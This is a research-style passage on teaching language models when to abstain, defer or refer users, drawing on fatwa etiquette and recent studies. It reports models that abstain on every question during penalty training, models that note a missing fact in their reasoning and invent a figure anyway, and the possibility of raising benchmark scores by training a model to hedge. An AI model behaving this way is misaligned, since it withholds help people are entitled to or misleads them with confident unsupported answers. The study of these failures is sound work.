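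With λ = 20, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This scores zero, which is better than answering everything, but a model that never answers is useless. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how training can get stuck at total abstention even if the model could earn points on some of the questions.

A model risks learning to abstain too often when answering every question would lose points on average. For a model that is right 84% of the time, this happens once λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 5. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer, and because the model uses some of the same internal processing for every question, it also starts abstaining on questions it can solve. If a is the chance that the model answers, the training signal that changes this chance is proportional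 to a × (1 − a). That product is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when a is 0.01, so training does little to correct a model that has almost stopped answering. Developers usually add a second training signal that moves the model back towards its original behaviour, but in this setting it shrinks by the same factor.

Meanwhile the average reward climbs towards zero, so the developer's chart shows steady improvement. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was abstaining within ten training steps on questions it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with λ = 1. Once all the sampled replies to a question are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so there is no difference in reward for the model to learn from.

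One remedy is to make unnecessary abstention costly. *TIAR* (2026) derives a reward for abstaining that depends on p, the share of the model's own attempts at the question that succeed:

reward for abstaining = 1 − 2p.

The model gains 1 for abstaining on a question it always gets wrong, and loses 1 for abstaining on a question it always gets right.

Che and colleagues prefer to leave abstention out of training. During training, their model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It gets points for correct answers, plus a score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This score is highest on average when c matches the answer's chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.70. Once people use the model, the developer applies a threshold to c, and the model abstains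 below it.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method with a model trained in much the same way to report its confidence. The two did about equally well when errors carried little or no penalty. At the strictest threshold, for a penalty of λ = 10, the confidence model got 42.7% of the mathematics problems right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained for that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. Even so, reporting confidence seems better suited to an advisory model, because a developer can apply a different threshold to each question without training a new model.

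A developer could also leave the model unchanged and train a separate checker. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, training the checker on 8,000 of the model's answers to judge whether an answer was right. On one set of trivia questions, using the checker instead of the model's own calibrated confidence raised the share of questions the system answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Their changes to the reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, though they trained on only 504 questions. On a second set of questions, the checker still helped, but the system scored worse than one that never answered, so what the checker had learned from the first dataset didn't fully carry over.

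### Learning from a prompted copy

All of these methods need answers that a program can check. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trains a model to abstain without them. It uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" gets a short instruction to answer if the information given is enough and otherwise to abstain. The "student" doesn't get this instruction, but training makes it behave as if it did.

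The training used a single arithmetic problem, in which the model has to work out the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the first 16 minutes, but the problem doesn't give the price of those 16 minutes, so it has no answer.

1. The student writes 32 replies to the problem.
2. At every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word), the teacher reads what the student has written so far, and the program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next word.
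3. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.
4. The student writes 32 new replies, and the cycle repeats, ten times in all.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = average over replies of [(1/T) × sum over positions t of D_t],

D_t = sum over words v of S(v) × log[S(v) / R(v)],

where T is the length of the reply, and S(v) and R(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to word v at that position. Suppose the student is about to invent a price, with a probability of 0.8 on "assume" and 0.2 on "cannot", while the teacher has 0.3 and 0.7. D_t is then about 0.53. It is zero where the two agree, so training concentrates on the places where the instruction would have changed the reply. Dividing by T keeps a long, rambling reply from counting more than a short one.

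Li and Gu tested the result on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, of which 404 had no answer as written. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Correct on answerable questions (%) | False abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Original with the instruction | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7 | 90.0 | 0.9 |
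| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |

Ten updates on one problem increased abstention more than a pass through a thousand problems. Li and Gu suggest that the solvable problems in the larger set diluted the training, because student and teacher already agreed on them. The increase depended on the price missing from the payphone problem, not on the arithmetic. When Li and Gu added the price and trained on that version, the model abstained on 45.8% of unanswerable questions, slightly less often than before training.

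The increase in false abstentions looks small, but more than half of the test questions had no answer. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 real questions are unanswerable. Training would then lead the model to abstain correctly on about 20 more of those 50, but to answer about 33 fewer of the other 950 correctly. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, training helps only when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable. It could be worthwhile at a lower share if an invented answer is much worse than a withheld one.

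The method has other limits. Li and Gu tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the smallest did best after four updates and then became less accurate. The method also works only if the model already responds to the instruction, because the model can't learn to detect that something is missing from a prompted copy that doesn't detect it.

### Identifying a gap and answering anyway

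One of the test questions gives the hourly price of physical therapy and says that John went for six weeks, but doesn't give his number of hours. The original Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that there was not enough information. It then concluded that the answer was probably supposed to be a number, assumed one hour a week and answered $750.

Li and Gu had another model read the reasoning for all 404 unanswerable questions without seeing the final answers. In 316 cases the original model had explicitly identified the problem, and in 135 of those (42.7%) it gave an unsupported answer anyway. After training, the model identified the problem in 356 cases and answered anyway in 16 of those (4.5%).

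The model's internal activity also suggests that it could mostly detect unanswerable questions before this training. A simple classifier reading that activity could tell answerable from unanswerable questions almost equally well before and after training, which changed how the model responded to them. The model had probably answered them anyway because earlier training rewarded a final answer on problems that always had one. *Honesty over Accuracy* includes an example from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply to an ambiguous salary problem and then gave a wrong figure.

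This is encouraging for the wife's question about her three messages. A model that can detect that her husband's intention is missing may need only a little training to stop assuming one. Such training helps less when a model has a false belief about what the Hanafi school holds, because the model then has no missing information to detect.

Li and Gu also checked whether the training had made the model refuse more in general. On a separate test, it still refused none of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it refused slightly more of the harmful ones than before. So it seems possible to train a model to abstain when it lacks information without making it refuse more harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

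### What carries over to normative advice

These researchers trained their models on trivia, puzzles, mathematics and medical exams. Training on questions with missing facts probably carries over best to moral and legal questions. One of Li and Gu's other training examples asked which decision an unspecified policy requires in a case with missing criteria. It contained no numbers, and training on it alone raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 74.0%. Advising a couple on their marriage is a very different task, but the result suggests that learning to abstain doesn't depend on arithmetic.

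The reply would have to change, though, from "this question is unanswerable" to a request for facts or a conditional answer. Self-distillation could in principle teach this, because the teacher's instruction can contain any rule that the model can already follow. A developer could put al-Nawawi's rules on the form of an answer in the instruction, then train the model to follow those rules without the instruction. This would need no answer key, but it would also train the model to repeat any mistakes it makes when given the instruction.

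Penalty-based training also works for questions such as what a named school holds, because specialists can write the answer key. It works badly where the experts disagree. Suppose six of ten qualified advisers would tell the son to end his father's treatment, and one of the ten, chosen at random, marks each reply. No verdict can then be marked right more than 60% of the time. With λ = 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, so the model scores best by never answering, however well it reasons. If the developer uses the majority view as the answer key instead, a model that can predict the majority gets full marks for telling the son, without qualification, to end the treatment, even though four of the ten advisers would not give that advice. Neither marking method teaches the model to explain what the advisers disagree about.

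### A proposed training set

The following design is an untested proposal. Specialists would write questions in pairs that differ in one fact, one school or one stake, and label each question with the form of reply it should get. The pairs would follow the model of the payphone problem and its solvable twin, which differ in one sentence.

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
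| A fact | The couple follow Islamweb's rulings, and the wife doesn't know what her husband intended. *Ask for the fact.* | He has told her that he meant one divorce. *Give a verdict.* |
| The school | She doesn't say whose rulings they follow. *Ask, or give a conditional answer.* | They both follow the Hanafi office in Birmingham. *Give that office's ruling and name it.* |
| The stake | The son asks about pausing a treatment that doctors can restart tomorrow. *Give a tentative view with reasons.* | The doctors can't restart it. *Withhold a verdict and ask what his father wanted.* |
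| Nothing relevant | The husband used WhatsApp. *Same reply in both.* | He used ordinary text messages. *Same reply in both.* |

The last row is a control. Without such pairs, a model could learn to change its reply whenever the wording changes slightly.

Several experts from each school would label every question independently, and the developer would keep all their labels. Suppose seven of ten experts would ask the wife for a fact, two would give a conditional answer and one would give a verdict. A majority label records only "ask", as if all ten had agreed. Instead, the model can learn to predict the shares, with the loss

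−[0.7 × log q(ask) + 0.2 × log q(conditional) + 0.1 × log q(verdict)],

where each q is the probability the model gives to that form. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the shares. The developer can then decide what to do with a split, for example by choosing the form that would do the least harm if the minority were right. Picking a form at random in those proportions would be a mistake, since the wife would get a different kind of answer each time she asked.

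Each label should also identify the expert's school of thought. The kidney decisions that Dickerson and colleagues used for training lacked this kind of information.

For reinforcement learning, the developer needs a reward for choosing the right form of response. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) offers a precedent by giving a model credit for "No Answer" only on questions that the researchers labelled unanswerable. A stricter rule would pair questions and give credit only if the model gets both right. Suppose one question calls for a verdict and the other for a request for facts. A model that always asks for facts would get half marks if each question counted separately, but nothing under the stricter rule.

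### What could go wrong

The model might learn to abstain based on a question's topic instead of its own uncertainty. If most of the training questions about divorce are labeled "ask", the model may learn to associate the word "divorce" with that label and ask for more facts even when someone only wants to know how long the waiting period is. Each topic should include as many questions that call for a verdict as questions that don't. The developer should also leave a few topics out of training and test whether the model still distinguishes the two versions of a pair on those topics.

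Length is another misleading clue, because the version with the extra fact tends to be longer. Adding an irrelevant sentence to some of the shorter versions would help. Training may also make a model too quick to conclude that something is missing. If a wife has already said what her husband intended, the model shouldn't ask her another five questions. Li and Gu found that longer training on one unanswerable problem gradually increased false abstention on hard science questions, where a real gap in knowledge can look like a missing premise.

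A more serious problem is that the labels describe what an expert can answer, which may differ from what the model can answer. A Hanafi scholar may rightly label a question "verdict" when the model has never learned the ruling, and training on that label would teach the model to make one up. Before training, the developer would have to test whether the model can state each ruling correctly and, if it can't, give it the text or change the label. The test would have to be repeated for every new model.

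The experts may also have their own incentives. Scholars who believe that nobody should take a fatwa from a machine might label nearly everything "see a scholar", and the model would learn their opinion of AI along with their knowledge of the law. Asking them to label each question as if a junior mufti had received it might reduce this. Showing some of the pairs to laypeople would also help, because they can say which replies would have given them nothing to act on.

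Three hundred pairs with nine experts each would require 5,400 judgements and a lot of scholars' time. But if Li and Gu's result holds for questions like these, a few dozen pairs might be enough for training wherever the model can already detect what is missing. Most of the experts' work could then go into testing.

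## Referring the questioner and correcting earlier answers

A model that abstains still has to tell the questioner where to go next. If it does answer and the answer turns out to be wrong, someone should tell the person who relied on it. The manuals for muftis have rules for both.

### Where jurists sent their questioners

*The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* by al-Nawawi quotes al-Khatib's rule that a mufti who can't work out an answer should direct the questioner to another mufti or, if there is none, wait until he knows the answer. Al-Khatib and al-Saymari also wanted a jurist to leave questions about words in the Quran to experts in interpretation, unless a legal ruling depended on the word. Al-Nawawi saw little reason for this if the jurist knew the answer.

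Quintus Mucius Scaevola, a Roman jurist, referred people to others even though he probably could have answered their questions himself. Valerius Maximus, in *Book 8, chapters 8-15*, of his collection of anecdotes, says Scaevola sent clients to Furius and Cascellius when they had questions about the law on land pledged to the state as security. According to Smith, in *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, Scaevola was learned in every department of the law, but Furius and Cascellius knew this part especially well because they dealt in such land themselves. Their trade also gave them an interest in how the law was interpreted, which a client might have wanted to know before taking their advice.

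Abu Musa, a companion of Muhammad, referred questioners to Ibn Mas'ud after getting an inheritance ruling wrong. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 6736*, a report from one of the most respected hadith collections, people asked him how to divide an estate among a daughter, a son's daughter and a sister. He gave half to the daughter and half to the sister, and said Ibn Mas'ud would agree. Ibn Mas'ud disagreed. Following a ruling of Muhammad's, he gave half to the daughter, a sixth to the son's daughter and the remaining third to the sister. When Abu Musa heard this, he told the questioners not to ask him for verdicts as long as Ibn Mas'ud was among them. Amanpuri, in *Ruling on Issuing Fatwas Based on Personal Opinion in Islam*, quotes the medieval commentator Ibn Hajar, who took these words to imply that Abu Musa had retracted his first answer.

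Abu Musa seems to have been confident when he gave the wrong answer, so a rule of referring people only when in doubt would not have helped. He learned of his mistake because he had sent the questioners for a second opinion and they came back. A chatbot's users rarely come back with a second opinion unless it asks them to. His new policy was also broader than his mistake justified, since a single error about inheritance is weak evidence of how well he answered questions on prayer.

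Referral can also leave the questioner with no answer at all. Ibn Abi Layla, an early scholar, said that he had met 120 of Muhammad's companions from Medina. When someone asked one of them a question, he passed it to another, who passed it to another, until it came back to the first. Al-Nawawi quotes this as an example of admirable caution, but none of the learned men consulted had answered the question. If each adviser independently passes on nine questions in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten advisers in a row will pass on the same question. A model could reduce this risk by asking whom the person has already consulted and what those advisers said.

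### Learning to defer

The thresholds described so far depend on the model's confidence and on the costs of error and silence. They usually ignore how good the human who takes over will be on that particular question. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to take this into account, which they called learning to defer. They compared it with the older method of charging the model a fixed penalty for each case it passes on:

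fixed rejection: cost = the model's loss if it answers, or a constant if it passes

learning to defer: cost = the model's loss if it answers, or the human's loss if it passes

They proved that the two methods are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise, the methods can lead to opposite decisions. In one of their examples, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so a fixed threshold would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting these melanomas, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. It should also defer less often on patients from a group that the doctor is biased against.

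Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule for a question x:

defer if P(expert is right, given x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right, given x).

This is the earlier comparison of p with r, the chance that the questioner's other adviser is right, but with r estimated separately for each question. The invented figures below are for a wife who can reach one local scholar, and they show how this comparison differs from a fixed threshold of 0.8.

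| Question | Model right | Scholar right | Fixed threshold | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the waiting period? | 0.97 | 0.95 | Answer | Answer |
| What did his phrase mean in their dialect? | 0.85 | 0.98 | Answer | Refer |
| Does state law recognise the divorce? | 0.70 | 0.50 | Hold back | Answer |

The last row also shows a weakness of the method, which assumes that either the model or the expert must decide. It therefore releases the model's poor answer when the expert's would be worse. An adviser can do better by saying that the answer is uncertain and looking for a lawyer.

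A developer also needs a record of how well the human has answered similar questions. Such records are hard to get, which is why Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. For a disputed religious question, the developer would again have to judge whether answers are right according to a named school.

### Tired experts and long queues

An expert's reliability can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks the expert's recent record and defers less when the expert starts making mistakes. It did better than ordinary learning to defer in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. The system learns how reliable the expert is only from the cases it hands over, and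 only if someone later checks the expert's decisions.

Experts are also in short supply. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a queue of questions waiting for human review. Each new referral takes up an expert's time and delays the questions behind it. The total cost of adding a question to the queue, M, takes the place of A in the earlier cost rule, so the system should refer when the model's chance of being right is below

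1 − M/E.

With E at 10, M might be 1 when the queue is empty and 4 when it is long. The threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 as the queue grows. When the queue is empty, the system would refer an answer that is 75% likely to be right, but it would release the same answer when the queue is long.

The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is from only the answers it refers, because nobody checks the ones it releases. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it treat the model as unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise. On mathematics and medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when the experts were overloaded and none when they could keep up. The method assumes that experts are always right.

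It also applies the same penalty for waiting to every question, which would be a mistake for a fatwa service. Al-Nawawi tells a mufti with several written questions in front of him to take them in order of arrival, and to draw lots if he can't tell which came first. But the mufti may put a woman or a traveller first, for example if the traveller's group would otherwise leave without him, unless doing so would badly harm the others waiting. In a modern queue, a wife whose waiting period is about to end should go ahead of someone asking about a prayer missed last year.

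The model sometimes needs only one fact from the expert. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which combining the expert's information with the machine's is more accurate than leaving the decision to either one. If the model has the text of the Hanafi rules but doesn't know how people in the husband's town use a phrase, it could ask a local scholar about the phrase alone, which also takes less of the scholar's time than referring the whole question.

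### What clinicians did when an AI abstained

Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention by assuming that when an AI abstains, people make the same decision they would have made without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. For each condition, the clinicians decided whether to treat it, and the researchers compared their choices with diagnoses several physicians had made from the full records.

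Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was mostly wrong about at least one condition. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of its predictions. For the other 134, they replaced only the bad predictions with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message to mean that the patient might or might not have the condition and that they should judge for themselves.

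These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite need | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians didn't decide as they would have without it. Abstention eliminated the unnecessary treatments that the bad predictions had caused, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they had without AI. Compared with no AI, the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

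They suggest that clinicians may have taken the AI's silence as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions, or that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. However, the study wasn't large enough to test that comparison, and the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

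The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the change. They also knew that no patient's life depended on their choices. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and only about one in nine of the hidden predictions was correct, but a real system would choose less accurately.

A chatbot's users could easily make the same mistake. If the model gives the wife the length of the waiting period and explains that her husband can take her back, but then says that it can't judge whether the messages were a divorce, she may conclude that they probably weren't. The model should state that its silence on that point is no evidence either way. A scholar who receives the model's partial answer with the question may also be influenced by what the model left out, so it might be safer to send the question alone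 and compare the answers afterwards.

### When no suitable adviser is within reach

Al-Nawawi required a layperson with no mufti nearby to travel to one, however far away. Some early Muslims travelled for days and nights over a single question. If nobody anywhere could tell the person the ruling, al-Nawawi held that no obligation or prohibition applied and that God would not blame the person for what they did.

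Few people with a phone are in that position, because fatwa offices answer questions online. But many can't get a suitable answer in time, or can't pay for one, and some of the users in Anthropic's data had turned to Claude for that reason. For them, a referral's value depends on whether they will reach the adviser as well as on how good the adviser is. If q is the chance that the wife reaches a scholar, r the chance that he is right and N the harm of ending up with no answer, then

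harm of referring = q × (1 − r) × E + (1 − q) × N

harm of answering = (1 − p) × E.

Let E be 10, N be 5, r be 0.95 and p be 0.7. Answering causes an average harm of 3. If she has a 90% chance of reaching the scholar, referring her causes an average harm of 0.95 and is clearly better. If her chance is only 30%, referring her causes an average harm of 3.65, and the model should answer even though the scholar is much more reliable than it is. The two options cause equal average harm when her chance is about 44%.

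The model can also give a provisional answer and refer her, as long as having that answer doesn't make her stop looking. It can raise q by doing some of the work that "consult a qualified scholar" leaves to her. Al-Nawawi wanted someone skilled at formulating questions to write the paper submitted to the mufti, and one leading jurist answered only papers that a particular learned man in his town had written. A model could do this for the wife by drafting a short message with the husband's exact words in their original language, the dates, any earlier divorces and a space for him to state his intention himself. It could then name an office that follows the couple's school and tell her to mention the deadline. She should read the draft before anyone sends it, since it describes a very private part of her life.

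### Rules on licensed advice

AI companies also push people towards professionals through their terms of use, though mainly to protect themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI barred people from using its tools for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The law firm Baker Donelson explains in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would still answer such questions, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as one way that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users.

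Such a rule puts the duty to refer on the questioner, who is least able to carry it out. The model may tell a wife in India exactly what the 2019 law means for her marriage, even though under the terms she shouldn't have used it for that without a lawyer. Al-Nawawi also required questioners to check whom they were asking, but he didn't excuse the mufti for that reason. In many countries issuing a fatwa requires no licence, so the policy wouldn't clearly cover the religious half of her question.

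New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would forbid the operator of a chatbot to let it give substantive advice that, if a person gave it, would count as practicing law or certain other professions without a license. Users could sue the operator for damages, even if it had told them they were talking to a machine. This is the opposite of al-Isfarayini's view that an unqualified adviser owes nothing.

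The bill would add to companies' existing incentive to withhold answers, since users could sue over a wrong answer but not over a withheld one. A law could reduce this imbalance by protecting general legal information, conditional answers that cite their source, and referrals to free services.

### When the mufti changes his mind

A mufti who retracts a fatwa must tell the questioner before the questioner acts on it. If the questioner has already acted and the fatwa contradicted decisive evidence, the mufti must still tell him, and the questioner must undo what he did. If the fatwa was a reasonable opinion on a disputed matter, a finished act stands, because one scholar's reasoning does not cancel another's. A marriage is different because it continues. Al-Nawawi says that a man who married because of a fatwa, and stays married because of it, must separate from his wife once the mufti retracts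 it.

Ibn al-Salah added a rule for muftis who report the doctrine of a school. If such a mufti finds that his answer clearly contradicted the founder's text, the questioner must undo the act, even if other schools would accept it. This is probably the most useful rule for a model. Suppose a model told the wife that the Birmingham office would count explicit wording repeated three times as one divorce. Although the underlying question is disputed, the statement about that office is false, and someone should correct it.

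A provider that stores conversations could find many of these errors by having a newer model reread old answers, but it would need specialists to check the flagged answers before contacting anyone. If 2% of 10,000 stored answers are wrong, and the newer model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, it will flag 180 wrong answers and 490 correct ones. Warning all 670 people without that check would needlessly frighten the 490 who received correct answers.

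Contacting people to correct an earlier answer can put them at risk. If a wife asked about divorce, for example, the notification could appear on a phone or in an account she shares with her husband. When it answers, the model could ask, "Do you want to hear from us if this answer turns out to be wrong, and where is it safe to write?" The provider can't reach people who deleted the conversation or used the service without an account, so it should also publish serious corrections where those people can find them.

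Changes of view on disputed questions are harder to handle. One version of a model may lean towards counting the messages as one divorce and the next towards three, without any new evidence. If each version's view counted as a fatwa, each software update could change whether a couple had to separate. Reporting what named authorities hold mostly avoids this problem, because the answer needs correcting only if the report was wrong or an authority changes its ruling.

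The manual also covers answers given by other muftis. If the questioner's paper already has a reasonable answer from another qualified mufti, the second mufti writes his own view without criticising it. If the answer is plainly wrong and nobody else will point this out, he must not stay silent. He should strike it out or replace it if he can, or else write the correct answer beside it. Users often paste another chatbot's reply into a conversation, and a model could treat it the same way.

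### Compensation

Al-Nawawi doubted al-Isfarayini's view of who should pay for a decisively wrong fatwa and considered two alternatives. One was to apply the rules for people who deceive others about stolen property or in marriage. The other was to hold that the mufti owes nothing, because a fatwa doesn't compel anyone to act.

The second argument would suit AI companies, since no chatbot forces its users to obey. It is less convincing when the company has trained the model to sound authoritative and the user had no practical way to check. A provider could instead promise to cover certain losses, such as court fees that someone paid because the model gave the wrong filing deadline. Money can't restore a marriage that ended because of a false report, but it could pay for a scholar and a lawyer to help the couple work out where they stand. Such a promise would also give the company a financial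 reason to look for its mistakes, though it might discourage the company from announcing them unless it owed the same amount whether or not it did.

### When the same question comes again

A mufti who remembers his earlier answer and the evidence for it may repeat it. Otherwise, he has to examine the question again, on the view al-Nawawi considers stronger. Al-Nawawi is more lenient towards the questioner, who can assume that the mufti hasn't changed his mind and so may generally rely on the first answer when the same thing happens again. Another jurist required the questioner to ask again unless the problem came up so often that asking would be a burden.

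That assumption is poor for a chatbot because the company may have replaced the model in the meantime. A provider that reuses stored answers to save money should therefore keep the source and date with each one, and reuse it only if the source has not changed. An answer about instant triple divorce in India written before the 2019 law would fail that check. If the model has no source for an earlier answer, it should work the question out again and tell the user if the result has changed.

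## Testing whether a model abstains on the right questions

After setting a threshold and training a model, a developer still has to test whether the model abstains on the right questions. The abstention rate alone doesn't show this. Suppose 100 of 200 test questions have no answer. A model that abstains on exactly those 100 and a model that abstains on 100 questions at random both have a rate of 50%, but only the first is useful.

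### Two versions of each question

A better test, like the proposed training set, uses paired versions of a question, only one of which has an answer. The tester counts wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions separately. Demir's altered court passages worked similarly.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models like this on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question had four options plus "I abstain from answering". In the second version, the team replaced the correct option with another wrong one. These are the results for four of the models, with the last column worked out from the published rates:

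| Model | Abstained, right option present (%) | Abstained, right option missing (%) | Right among answers given, right option present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | about 92 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | about 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | about 59 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | about 58 |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false. That seems too harsh, because a model that can't reliably pick the right option should abstain even when that option is listed. Out of 100 questions with a right option, Astra got about 34 right and 3 wrong, and abstained on the rest. Sol got about 58 right and 42 wrong. On these figures, Astra does less harm than Sol unless withholding an answer is more than about 60% as bad as giving a wrong one.

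Astra may still have abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly. To find out, a tester would need a third run in which the model has to choose an option, and could then count its correct answers to the questions it had abstained on.

The second column is more worrying because removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. Astra picked an option 37% of the time when the right one was there and 26% of the time when it wasn't. Some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible, though, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

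The study also suggests how large such a test has to be. With 194 pairs and three attempts at each version, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's 11-point rise ran from about 6 to 17 points. The rises for six of the other models were too small to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Detecting a difference of three or four points will take many more than 200 pairs.

### AbstentionBench

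Many researchers now use questions from AbstentionBench, a collection that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, built from 20 datasets. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and it covers six situations in which a model should abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
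- The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
- The context lacks a fact that the answer requires.
- It isn't clear what the person is asking.

One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, that leaves out the dog's weight. The datasets also include moral dilemmas and medical cases.

The wife's question fits the fifth situation, because her husband's intention is missing. Her other difficulty, that the authorities disagree, doesn't fit any of the six well. The fourth comes closest, but the position of the Hanafi office in Birmingham is not a personal viewpoint. A good score on AbstentionBench would therefore not show whether a model can handle a dispute between schools.

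Models of the time abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing information. Larger models were no better at abstaining; for example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well, on average, as the 8-billion version.

The most surprising result was that reasoning models abstained less on unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such pairs and found that abstention was 24% lower on average, and lower even in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning models had trained on. Giving one of them more room to reason made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and on some questions made it worse. Like Li and Gu, they suspect the cause is training that rewards a definite answer, and they found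 doubts in the reasoning that were missing from the final reply.

Work from 2026 mostly supports this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4, when given robot instructions with accompanying images, abstained less if it was set to reason harder.

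The loss seems to be reversible. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models usually detected the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Penalising reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. Reasoning also does not stop every current model from abstaining. All eight models in the Arctic test were set to reason hard, and one abstained more than half the time.

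Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked people to judge whether questions were answerable. The 83 people whose results they kept were more accurate at this than the reasoning models were at abstaining. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free replies. But the models' instructions included a warning that information might be missing.

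### What counts as an abstention

AbstentionBench uses a small language model to judge whether each reply is an abstention. A reply counts if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. FiqhQA, a test of Islamic law, counts only "I don't know". Suppose a model tells the wife, "Many scholars would say you are still married, though opinions differ." AbstentionBench's judge would probably record an abstention, whereas FiqhQA's would mark the reply as right or wrong. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on AbstentionBench by training it to hedge, which al-Nawawi told muftis not to do.

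The judge also makes mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, though *TIAR* gives the figure as 82.3%. If a judge is right 88% of the time on both kinds of reply, and a model really abstains on a share t of the questions, then

measured abstention = 0.88 × t + 0.12 × (1 − t) = 0.12 + 0.76 × t.

A model that never abstains would appear to abstain 12% of the time, and a real 20-point difference between two models would appear to be about 15 points.

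For an advisory model, the judge should label each reply as a verdict, conditional answer, request for facts, hedge, referral, refusal or silence. The developer can then compare these labels with the kind of reply that experts wanted. The judge should also check the content, because a model can ask for the wrong fact. *Abstain-R1* (2026) partly does this by scoring whether a model declined an unanswerable question separately from how well it then clarified the problem.

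### FiqhQA

The existing test closest to the wife's question is FiqhQA, described in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025). It has 120 questions on worship, charity, marriage and divorce, drawn from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard reference. Each question has an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools, in Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Maliki and Hanafi schools don't prescribe it, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do.

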